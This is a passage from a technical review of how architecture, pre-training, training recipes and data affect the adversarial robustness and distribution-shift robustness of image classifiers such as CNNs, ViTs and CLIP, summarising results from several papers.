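Weight sharing can even increase sensitivity to worst-case perturbations. A convolutional layer followed by an average over all positions gives the same output wherever an object appears, at least if the image wraps around at its edges. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, analyse how this property can increase sensitivity, using two images of $d$ pixels. One has a single white dot (value 1) on a grey background (value 0), and the other has a black dot (value −1) in the same place.

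A linear classifier gives each image $x$ the score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1, and classifies the image by the sign of that score. Without further constraints, it can put all its weight on the pixel with the dot. The scores are then 1 and −1, and each image lies at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, whatever the number of pixels.

A shift-invariant classifier has to recognize the white dot at every position, so every weight must be positive. The distance to the boundary in the worst position is the smallest weight. Since the squares of the weights add up to 1, that weight is largest when all are equal:

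$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \quad\text{for all } i, \qquad \text{distance to the boundary} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 50{,}176$ and $\sqrt d = 224$, so the distance falls from 1 to $1/224$, or about 0.0045. Darkening every pixel by $1/50{,}176$ reaches the boundary. If black and white are the ends of the usual 0 to 255 scale, that is about 1/400 of one step, and the white dot is still clearly visible. Singla and colleagues prove more generally that a shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the sum of the pixel values, so it can't separate images of equal average brightness.

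Singla and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear networks with two layers and infinite width, whose training can be described exactly. On the two dots, the convolutional network again learns a boundary at distance $1/\sqrt d$, while the fully connected network learns one at distance 1. Trained networks of finite width came close to both predictions.

Even so, the narrow margin results from what training finds in these networks, and shift invariance doesn't require it. A white dot and a black dot are $\sqrt2$ apart if they are in different places and 2 apart if they are in the same place. A nonlinear classifier that gives an image the class of the nearest dot, across all shifts, would be shift invariant, and every dot image would be at least $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$ from its boundary for any $d$.

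Another of their experiments shows that the effect can reverse. They built one class from sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies and the other from waves with even frequencies. Each wave averages zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the classes. A trained shift-invariant CNN could, and with 50 waves per class its average distance to an adversarial example was 0.272, against 0.129 for a fully connected network. When the classes consisted of orthogonal random vectors instead, the fully connected network had the larger distance, 0.113 against 0.033 for the CNN. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, while shifting a random vector produces many new directions that the CNN has to classify alike.

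In the best test on real images, Singla and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each network had one layer of 1,000 filters as large as the image, and only the padding around the image varied. Without padding, each filter fits in one position and the network is fully connected, while with full padding each filter is applied at every position. The share of images that kept their predicted class after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to PGD attacks fell as the networks became more shift invariant.

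The evidence is weaker at larger scale because it comes from released models that differ in many other ways. ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were less shift invariant than BiT ResNets and more robust to PGD attacks. However, ViTs learn much of the shift invariance that their design lacks. ViT-B/16 gave two shifted copies of an image the same class 83.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the smaller BiT ResNet.

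### The frequencies that convolution favours

Convolution can influence robustness even when it doesn't limit what a network can represent. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks without activation functions. Such a network computes a single linear function $\langle\beta,x\rangle$ however many layers it has, and both fully connected and convolutional versions can represent every such function. Trained by gradient descent on two classes that a linear function can separate, they nevertheless end up with different ones. Under the constraint $y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle\ge1$ for every training image $x_n$ with label $y_n=\pm1$, the two designs favour

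$$\text{fully connected: } \min\|\beta\|_2, \qquad \text{convolutional with } L \text{ layers: } \min\|\widehat\beta\|_{2/L},$$

where $\widehat\beta$ lists the Fourier coefficients of $\beta$, the strengths of the wave patterns that make it up.

This happens because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients. In a two-layer network, each coefficient of $\beta$ is a product of one coefficient from each layer. Gradient descent favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights, and a product of size $b$ has the smallest sum of squares, $2b$, when both factors have size $\sqrt b$. The total penalty is therefore proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients of $\beta$, and minimizing that sum tends to set many of them to zero. With $L$ layers, the penalty per coefficient is $L\,b^{2/L}$, which favours sparse solutions more strongly as $L$ grows, although for more than two layers the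 proof guarantees only a stationary point of the minimization problem. In a fully connected network, depth makes no difference.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, worked out what this means for attacks. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of a linear classifier by

$$|\langle\beta,\delta\rangle| \le \|\widehat\beta\|_1\,\max_\omega|\widehat\delta(\omega)|.$$

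Minimizing $\|\widehat\beta\|_1$ maximizes robustness to perturbations with a limit on the size of each Fourier coefficient. A two-layer linear convolutional network therefore reaches this maximum on its training data without adversarial training. A fully connected linear network reaches the maximum for perturbations of limited Euclidean length instead, so neither design is more robust in general.

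The Fourier limit differs from the usual limit on pixel changes. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, changing one pixel by the full range gives every Fourier coefficient a size of $1/224\approx0.0045$. A faint wave of amplitude $1/255$ across the whole image has coefficients of about 0.44, nearly 100 times as large. The convolutional network's guarantee therefore protects more against changes to a few pixels than against faint regular patterns.

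In this theory, training matters as much as architecture. For a single-layer linear model, Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent gives maximum robustness to perturbations measured by Euclidean length, while coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, gives maximum robustness to perturbations measured by the largest pixel change. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), fully connected and convolutional linear networks that initially computed the same function followed different paths during training.

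These results assume separable data, training run to its limit and filters as wide as the image. Gunasekar and colleagues expected networks with activation functions and several filters per layer to have a related bias, but not the same one. Faghri and colleagues found no comparable protection in deep networks. Their attack changed each Fourier coefficient by at most $20/255$ and reduced accuracy almost to zero for leading defences on CIFAR-10, most of which were adversarially trained.

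The theory also doesn't specify which frequencies survive. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that the small filters of ordinary CNNs bias the network towards fine patterns. A filter that is narrow in space can't respond to only a narrow band of frequencies, so it also responds to some high ones.

To test this, they hid a class-specific signal in a chosen frequency band of the CIFAR-10 training and test images. Without the signal, linear networks with three hidden layers classified about 36% to 41% of images correctly. All the networks learned a low-frequency signal almost perfectly. With a high-frequency signal, the network with small shared filters reached 98.5%, while one with small filters but separate weights at each position reached 54.7%. Networks with full-width filters or full connections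 stayed at about 41%. Small filters and weight sharing both seem to be necessary for the strong bias.

The adversarial perturbations followed the same pattern. Those that fooled ViTs contained more low-frequency energy than those that fooled a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy, and using smaller patches shifted the ViT perturbations towards higher frequencies. But the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every architecture. These results suggest that architecture changes which perturbations work but doesn't make a network resistant. The effect also depends on the data. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency detail.

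### More pixels, more ways to attack

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace vulnerability to something most architectures share. Consider one unit connected to $d$ pixels. Standard practice is to start with random weights of variance $1/d$, so that the size of the output doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$. If an attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, the changes add up:

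$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;\approx\; \epsilon\, d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \epsilon\sqrt d.$$

Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a typical effect of only $\epsilon$. The adversarial effect is 7 times as large for a 224 by 224 pixel image as for a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for small perturbations, the same growth holds in deep networks with random starting weights, almost regardless of how the layers are connected. Their theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, so it doesn't automatically extend to self-attention. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a matching result from attacks on several random-weight architectures, where the distance to an adversarial example, relative to the size of the input, shrank in proportion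 to $1/\sqrt d$.

The theorem doesn't contradict the differences between CNNs and fully connected networks on the two dots, because it describes networks before training and those differences result from training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues can't prove that sensitivity still grows with input size after training, but it did in their experiments, after both ordinary and adversarial training. Strong regularization weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, so larger images don't inevitably make networks more sensitive.

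They also found that trained networks were much less sensitive to small changes in their training images than in test images. They suggest that, away from the training data, a network may fall back towards the sensitivity it had before training. If so, many architectures would share part of the vulnerability on new images, and switching between them would not remove it.

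## Architecture and pre-trained starting weights in adversarial training

After ordinary training, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both score 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so the test can't show any difference between their architectures. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, also found accuracies of about 0% for all their ordinarily trained models at a radius of 0.01 (about 2.5/255). To compare architectures under attacks this strong, researchers first have to train the networks on attacked images.

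Comparing adversarially trained models measures how well each architecture supports robustness training, not its intrinsic robustness. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with GELU performed equally well after adversarial training, but they trained both networks from scratch, and starting from pre-trained weights can change which architecture performs better.

### Four stages of training

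*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared three architectures of similar size (22 to 29 million weights) and compute (4.3 to 4.6 billion operations per image). ConvNeXt-T is a CNN that shrinks its feature map in stages, and ViT-S is an ordinary small ViT. The third, an isotropic ConvNeXt, cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and keeps the same grid throughout, as a ViT does, but uses depth-wise convolution instead of self-attention.

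Each architecture came in two versions, one with a patch stem and one with a convolutional stem. The patch stem uses patches 4 pixels wide in ConvNeXt-T and 16 pixels wide in the other two. The convolutional stem instead uses layers of overlapping 3 by 3 filters, two layers in ConvNeXt-T and four in the others. Each layer halves the image's width and height. The convolutional stem adds at most 3.3% to the number of weights and 8.8% to the computation.

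All the networks trained on ImageNet with two attack steps per image and a limit of 4/255. Singh and colleagues then changed the training in four cumulative stages:

1. The network starts from random weights and trains for 50 passes over the data, with random cropping as the only augmentation.
2. It starts instead from weights that ordinary training has produced on the same ImageNet images.
3. Training adds heavy augmentation: RandAug, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing.
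4. Adversarial training lasts 300 passes instead of 50.

These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent, on 5,000 validation images. The lead is ConvNeXt-T's score minus ViT-S's.

| Stage | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S, conv. stem | Lead | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ViT-S, patch stem | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 37.6 | 34.4 | +3.2 | 37.1 | 31.8 | +5.3 |
| Clean pre-training | 42.2 | 44.3 | −2.1 | 41.6 | 39.1 | +2.5 |
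| Heavy augmentation | 47.5 | 44.0 | +3.5 | 46.5 | 39.2 | +7.3 |
| 300 passes | 49.5 | 48.1 | +1.4 | 48.6 | 44.0 | +4.6 |

With convolutional stems, the ranking reverses twice. Clean pre-training adds 4.6 points to ConvNeXt-T and 9.9 to ViT-S, which puts the transformer ahead. Heavy augmentation adds 5.3 points to ConvNeXt-T and takes 0.3 from ViT-S, so the CNN leads again. Longer training helps ViT-S more, by 4.1 points against 2.0, but not enough to overtake. The interaction between architecture and starting weights is the change in ViT-S's advantage from the first stage to the second:

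$$I = (44.3-42.2)-(34.4-37.6) = 5.3.$$

That is larger than the gap between the two networks at any of the four stages. With patch stems, ConvNeXt-T leads throughout, by 2.5 to 7.3 points. Which architecture trains better therefore depends on the stem, the starting weights and the augmentation.

Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points from sampling alone, and Singh and colleagues report no repeated runs for these networks. The final 1.4-point lead is weak evidence that ConvNeXt-T is better, while the 5.3-point swing is harder to explain by chance.

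### Why the starting weights matter

The pre-training in the second stage adds no new images, so the gain must come from the starting weights and the extra computation used to produce them. According to Singh and colleagues, adversarial training on ImageNet is a hard optimization problem in which some runs fail completely, and starting with a low loss on clean images helps in the first phase. More pre-training data made little difference. In three tests, starting from ImageNet-21k weights changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points.

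Good starting weights also change which recipes work. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed. Bai and colleagues had to introduce augmentation gradually for a similar reason. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained XCiT, a transformer that borrows some features of CNNs, and gained most from weakening the augmentation. Their advice seems to contradict that of Singh and colleagues, but the two teams used different starting points and architectures.

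A similar benefit appears at larger attack radii. Singh and colleagues took networks that were already robust at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 29.6% robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a large XCiT at 8/255 from scratch, and it reached 28.7% with over three times as many weights.

Pre-training wasn't fully matched across the networks. ViT-S started from DeiT-S weights and ConvNeXt-T from its developers' weights, so each carried the effects of a different clean-training recipe. No public weights existed for the networks with convolutional stems, so the researchers reused the patch-stem networks' weights for every layer except the stem, then trained the whole network on clean images for another 100 epochs.

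Even using the same setting for both architectures can be unfair to one of them. In the third stage, with convolutional stems, raising the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%, but ViT-S only from 44.0% to 37.2%. A comparison that fixed weight decay at 0.5 would put the transformer 9.7 points ahead. Results for a single architecture also vary with the training recipe. In Singh and colleagues' comparison table, the patch-stem ViT-S scores 36.6%, 37.9%, 39.2% and 44.0% when trained by four different teams.

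### Convolution, attention and the layout of the network

Comparing the isotropic ConvNeXt with ViT-S comes close to a direct test of self-attention, because the ConvNeXt has a ViT's layout but mixes information between patches by convolution. With patch stems, the two models are within 0.7 points of each other at all four stages. The ConvNeXt scores 31.7% at the first stage and 44.2% at the last, and ViT-S scores 31.8% and 44.0%. With convolutional stems, ViT-S leads by 0.9 points at the first stage and by about 2 at the others.

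Attention therefore seems to add little or no robustness to the attack used in training, at least at this size. At the first stage, both networks start from random weights and the difference between them is within sampling error, so the 2-point lead in the later stages may reflect different starting weights.

When both models use patch stems and random starting weights, ConvNeXt-T beats the isotropic version by 5.4 points, although both are convolutional. ConvNeXt-T shrinks the feature map in stages, starts on a finer grid and has 6 million more weights. At least one of these differences matters more here than the choice between convolution and attention.

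### The stem and unseen perturbations

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may fail against another. Singh and colleagues tested for this with two attack limits that they never used in training. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the $\ell_2$ attack could make changes of Euclidean length up to 2, enough to alter 400 values by 0.1 each. The $\ell_1$ attack could make changes totalling up to 75, enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. Training had covered only small changes that could affect every pixel, whereas these attacks could concentrate larger changes in fewer pixels.

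The convolutional stem helped all three small architectures. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the patch stem, followed by accuracy with the convolutional stem:

| Network | $\ell_2$, random start | $\ell_1$, random start | $\ell_2$, final stage | $\ell_1$, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.9 → 40.2 | 8.8 → 18.6 | 38.0 → 48.4 | 14.9 → 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 20.8 → 40.0 | 4.0 → 23.8 | 36.6 → 49.2 | 14.9 → 27.9 |
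| ViT-S | 35.5 → 39.2 | 15.1 → 20.4 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |

The random-start columns give the clearer comparison, because in those runs the networks with convolutional stems had no additional clean training. Changing a tiny part of the isotropic ConvNeXt nearly doubled its $\ell_2$ accuracy and raised its $\ell_1$ accuracy about sixfold. The same change raised its accuracy against the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training by only 1.8 points.

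The benefit was much smaller in larger networks. After 50 passes, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 1.5 points under $\ell_2$ attack and 1.1 under $\ell_1$. It raised ViT-B's accuracy by 2.2 points under $\ell_2$ but lowered it by 1.9 under $\ell_1$. InternImage, a CNN that normally has a convolutional stem, lost only 1.3 and 1.4 points when the researchers gave it a patch stem.

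At that larger size, the choice of family mattered more. After 250 passes with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 56.1% to 54.7% on the attack used in training, but ViT-B led by 7.2 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 8.7 under $\ell_1$. This fits earlier evidence. *Exploring the Relationship Between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. According to Singh and colleagues, it found that ViTs' robustness transferred better to unseen attacks.

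### Can one stem serve both purposes?

Without adversarial training, large patches lowered error on noise, blur and other corruptions, while a stack of four small convolutions barely changed it. Singh and colleagues used such a stack as the stem of ViT-S. The two sets of results seem to support opposite designs.

Filter width might explain the conflict, since a wide filter can average out noise. Singh and colleagues varied the width of the first filter in ConvNeXt-T's two-layer stem. Narrowing it from 7 pixels to 5 and then 3 raised $\ell_2$ accuracy from 38.8% to 44.2% and then 47.8%, and $\ell_1$ accuracy from 18.7% to 21.2% and then 27.7%. Accuracy on the attack used in training fell slightly, from 47.6% to 46.2%. But the difference between 5 and 3 pixels became negligible once the networks had some clean training with their new stems. In ViT-S, stems that began with 7-pixel filters did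 better under $\ell_1$ attack than the stack of 3-pixel filters (32–33%, compared with 27.0%) but worse on the attack used in training.

The theory of a single linear filter doesn't explain the pattern either. If $w$ is the filter and $\epsilon$ the size limit, a perturbation $\delta$ can move the output by at most

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \epsilon\max_i|w_i| \;\;(\ell_1), \qquad |w\cdot\delta| \le \epsilon\,\|w\|_2 \;\;(\ell_2).$$

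For a filter that averages $k$ by $k$ pixels, these bounds are $\epsilon/k^2$ and $\epsilon/k$, so a wide patch should help against both attacks, but in the small networks it hurt. Trained patch filters probably aren't plain averages, and later layers can amplify what passes through the stem. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open.

No experiment seems to have settled whether the two aims conflict. Singh and colleagues didn't test corruptions, and the experiments with large patches didn't use adversarial training. The corruption results suggest a way to combine the aims, because one modified CNN nearly matched DeiT-S on ImageNet-C without a patch stem. Someone could adversarially train that network with the small-filter stem and test it on both kinds of perturbation.

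### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Many practical tasks have only a few thousand images, so adversarial training has to start from a network pre-trained on other data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests this case with 40 sets of pre-trained weights, two training losses, three fine-tuning protocols and six datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The two losses were TRADES and classic adversarial training, which uses only attacked images. The datasets had 1,020 to 6,922 training images each and covered flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, general objects and land use seen from above.

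The researchers tested each configuration on clean images, the three kinds of attack that Singh and colleagues used, and common corruptions. These five tests gave 7,200 measurements in total. The researchers tuned learning rates, weight decay and schedule separately for every configuration, within 140 minutes of computing time. This avoids imposing the same settings on every architecture, but slower networks get fewer trials within the limit.

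The best result came from ConvNeXt-B with supervised pre-training on ImageNet-21k (also known as ImageNet-22k), after 50 passes of full fine-tuning with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66.0% over the 30 combinations of dataset and test. Comparing it with ViT-B under the same protocol and loss shows how much depends on the starting weights. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Starting weights | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
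|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 54.7 | 41.7 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 66.0 | 30.7 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 56.7 | 25.9 |
| Image-text pairs (LAION-2B) | 64.7 | 42.8 |
| Image-text pairs, then supervised | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 55.4 | 30.9 |

ConvNeXt-B leads in five of the six rows, by 13 to 35 points, and trails slightly in the other. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k weights raises ConvNeXt-B's score by about 11 points and lowers ViT-B's by about 11. But on full ImageNet, Singh and colleagues found almost no effect from the larger dataset. Starting weights probably matter more when the target dataset is small, because adversarial training can then replace less of what the network learned in pre-training.

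Swin-B, also a transformer, averages 60.2% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, so the table doesn't show that attention makes models less robust. Its average is 3.5 points higher than that of ConvNeXt-B with the same sequence and 34 points higher than that of ViT-B. The low ViT-B scores may partly reflect difficulties with tuning. The smaller DeiT-S averages 44.0% from adversarially trained weights, compared with 30.9% for ViT-B, although larger networks usually do better in this study. But ConvNeXt-B needs about as much computation as ViT-B, so a shortage of tuning trials can't fully explain ViT-B's low scores.

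The effect of the loss also depends on the architecture. With ImageNet-21k weights, replacing classic adversarial training with TRADES raises ConvNeXt-B from 53.3% to 66.0%, but ViT-B only from 29.1% to 30.7%. On average across all the networks, TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid designs and made little difference to attention-based ones.

The ranking changes again with a smaller training budget. With only 5 passes of fine-tuning, the winning ConvNeXt-B configuration fell from first to 57th of 80 in the ranking that combines all the tests. The top four places went to ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet. When the researchers trained only the output layer, for 50 passes, an adversarially pre-trained DeiT-S took the first two places, one with each loss.

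These short-budget rankings compare mostly poor classifiers. The best average accuracy was 26% after 5 passes and 30% with output-layer training, and half the 5-pass configurations averaged under 6%. The rankings are still useful to someone with little computing time, since they show that robust starting weights help a lot when fine-tuning can't change the network much. With full fine-tuning for 50 passes, the best adversarially pre-trained network ranked only ninth.

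General conclusions about types of pre-training are less certain, because the types are spread unevenly across the architectures. All four networks with self-supervised pre-training on images alone are attention-based, and all the hybrids have supervised pre-training. An average for either group therefore mixes the effects of architecture and pre-training. EdgeNeXt, one of the best small networks, is labelled convolutional in the list of architectures but hybrid in the rankings, which affects the reported advantage of small hybrids. None of the networks has more than about 90 million weights, so the study doesn't cover the largest models.

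### The strongest ImageNet models in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests adversarially trained models with AutoAttack and also records the best result of any stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models in July 2026, when the newest dated from 2024. The top entry, a large Swin transformer (Swin-L) with an added operator called MeanSparse, had 62.12% accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 4/255.

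That figure is probably too high. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, which can make gradient-based attacks less effective. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without it. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports that the adapted attack lowers accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the original network's. The ImageNet entry may have the same weakness.

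The highest published figure still seems to be the 71.0% that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported for ViT-g/14, a ViT with about a billion weights. It isn't among the 30 models in Bunzel's analysis. The table sets it beside three strong models trained on ImageNet alone, all without MeanSparse:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Training compute ($10^{19}$ operations) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
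|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 198 | 1.8 | 77.0 | 57.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 5.3 | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The second and third rows are close to a matched comparison, because one team trained both networks on the same images with the same number of passes and attack steps. Swin-L leads by 1.1 points. The same team's base-size versions differ by only 0.3 points.

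The first row can't be compared directly with the other two, because its compute figure leaves out clean pre-training. Its score rises to 59.4% if the tester enlarges the images from 224 to 320 pixels, which puts it ahead of the other ConvNeXt-L and almost level with Swin-L. Singh and colleagues found that moderate enlargement helped all their networks at 4/255, even though more pixels give an attacker more values to change. But at 8/255, enlarging to 320 pixels lowered ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

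ViT-g/14 had five times as many weights as Swin-L, used 12 times the training compute and had access to about 1.3 billion captioned images in addition to ImageNet, so its 11.4-point lead does not measure the ViT's advantage over Swin. To reduce the compute needed for training, Wang and colleagues first used small images and weak attacks, then finished with a short phase of larger images and stronger attacks. The network was trained on attacked images in both phases, whereas the smaller studies used clean images for pre-training.

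Their intermediate results partly separate the effects of data and training time. For ViT-L/16, adding ImageNet-21k without lengthening training raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.7% to 56.1%. Longer training on the same data raised it to 58.3%. With 400 million captioned images and a still longer schedule, it reached 62.2%. The architecture was the same throughout, so data and training time account for the entire 7.5-point gain.

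Wang and colleagues also compared ViT with ConvNeXt under their own recipe. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B 54.2% to 52.5% under the PGD attack. With the 400 million additional images, ViT-L led ConvNeXt-L 62.2% to 58.5%. Data may have caused this reversal too, but so could model size, because the networks also grew from base to large. The small images may also have put ConvNeXt at a disadvantage. They made Swin's last feature map smaller than its attention window, so Wang and colleagues couldn't train Swin on them without changing its design. ConvNeXt shrinks its feature map in much the same way.

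Counting leaderboard places by architecture would also be misleading, because several high places for one design can come from a single training effort. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, their base-size versions, or models built on the two large networks' weights.

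Training data are fairly uniform on the leaderboard, where 29 of the 30 models in Bunzel's analysis used no additional data. The models' clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points below that of the same architecture after ordinary training, with differences ranging from a 20.5-point loss to a 0.4-point gain. However, Bunzel took some of the ordinary scores from torchvision's older weights, and for ResNet-50 the newer weights are between 4 and 5 points more accurate. The average gap would therefore look larger against a modern baseline.

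## Pre-training data and robustness to natural shifts

Pre-training data often affect robustness to natural shifts more than architecture does, as in Pinto and colleagues' comparison of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. Their figures don't show why pre-training on a larger dataset helps.

Pre-training on a very large dataset could make a network more robust to natural shifts in at least three ways. More varied images may teach the network features that also work on unfamiliar ones. The dataset may contain images much like those in the test, so the test is no longer unfamiliar. Or the network may have learned from a different signal, such as captions, or with a different objective, since few very large datasets have labels like ImageNet's. Only the benefit from variety clearly counts as learning to generalize. A network trained on millions of drawings may be very useful for recognizing drawings, but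 its score on ImageNet-Sketch is weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of image it has never seen.

### What made CLIP robust

OpenAI's CLIP drew attention to this problem. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a test set built years later using ImageNet's collection procedure, while CLIP models lose about 6. OpenAI's own tests suggested that neither architecture nor model size explained the difference.

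In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five other possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. This loss pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes the others apart. They measured effective robustness, which is how much a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts.

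To test the effect of training on captions, they needed images with both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images and named the result ImageNet-Captions. The text included the name of the correct class for 94% of the images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the captions with CLIP's loss and another on the labels with the ordinary classification loss. The caption-trained network was less accurate on ImageNet (31.5% against 48.7%), but both followed roughly the same trend from clean to shifted accuracy. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

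In this experiment, the caption-trained network recognized only 2.7% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy that low leaves little room for a difference in robustness to show.

Fang and colleagues ran a second experiment on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They started with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on those labels. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A ViT-B/16 trained with CLIP on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the SimCLR network was trained without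 a language model.

The other candidates also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. Over a hundred prompt combinations raised effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with image-only contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. For dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier work by Taori and others, in which training on random subsets lowered clean and shifted accuracy together along the usual trend. The remaining explanation was the distribution of the training images. They describe CLIP's distribution as more diverse, but switching datasets changes both the diversity of the training images and their similarity to the test sets.

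### When architecture and size count too

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* that architecture, model size, image resolution and even the choice of classes can substantially affect robustness, disputing the idea that almost nothing except data matters. Their evidence comes from about 650 released models and from networks they trained on JANuS, a collection of up to 2.4 million images in 100 ImageNet classes. With only 100 classes, a network can reach high accuracy without hundreds of millions of images.

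Their results on captions agree with the earlier study. A ResNet-50 trained on the labels of 2.4 million JANuS images was about as accurate on the shifted sets as the CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images.

Robustness differed between architectures trained on the same data. Trained on the same 1.2 million JANuS images, a ResNet-50 averaged 65.5% accuracy on four shifted test sets, while a ViT-S/16 of similar size averaged 46.4%. Among released models trained only on ImageNet, Feuer and colleagues compared VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, with VOLO-D5, a transformer variant from 2021. Averaged over three choices of classes, VGG-16 scored 19.5% on ImageNet-A and 25.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, while VOLO-D5 scored 70.7% and 55.0%. Larger models also tended to be more robust. The 100 most robust of the 650 models included 54 of the 86 with over 100 million weights, but only 13 of the 438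 with fewer than 50 million. The comparisons of released models are weak evidence about the effect of architecture or size alone, because training recipes improved over those years and large networks often get more data.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose two networks have clean accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and effective robustness $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and let $\beta$ be the trend that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. The difference between them on shifted images is

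$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted},2}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted},1} = \big[\beta(a_2)-\beta(a_1)\big] + \big[\rho_2-\rho_1\big].$$

Fang and colleagues count only the second bracket, while Feuer and colleagues count both. A better architecture that raises clean and shifted accuracy along the trend therefore has no effect by Fang and colleagues' measure but a large effect by Feuer and colleagues'. Someone who wants to deploy a classifier would care about the total, whereas $\rho$ shows whether a network handles unfamiliar images unusually well for its accuracy.

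The experiments also differed in what they varied. Fang and colleagues kept the architecture fixed in each of their main comparisons, so they couldn't detect an effect of architecture there. They also relied on the trend to extend their conclusions from networks with less than 40% or 50% accuracy to much more accurate ones. Feuer and colleagues object that some recent architectures don't follow the trend.

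One of their results nevertheless supports the view that training data affects robustness. A ResNet-50 trained on full ImageNet scored 95.6% on clean images of the 100 classes and 50.5% on shifted ones. Trained on about the same number of JANuS images, it scored 90.8% and 65.5%. Shifted accuracy rose by 15 points even though clean accuracy fell, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. JANuS has many more examples of each tested class than ImageNet, and it includes images from YFCC and LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Those web images may be more varied than ImageNet's photographs, but they may also look more like the test images.

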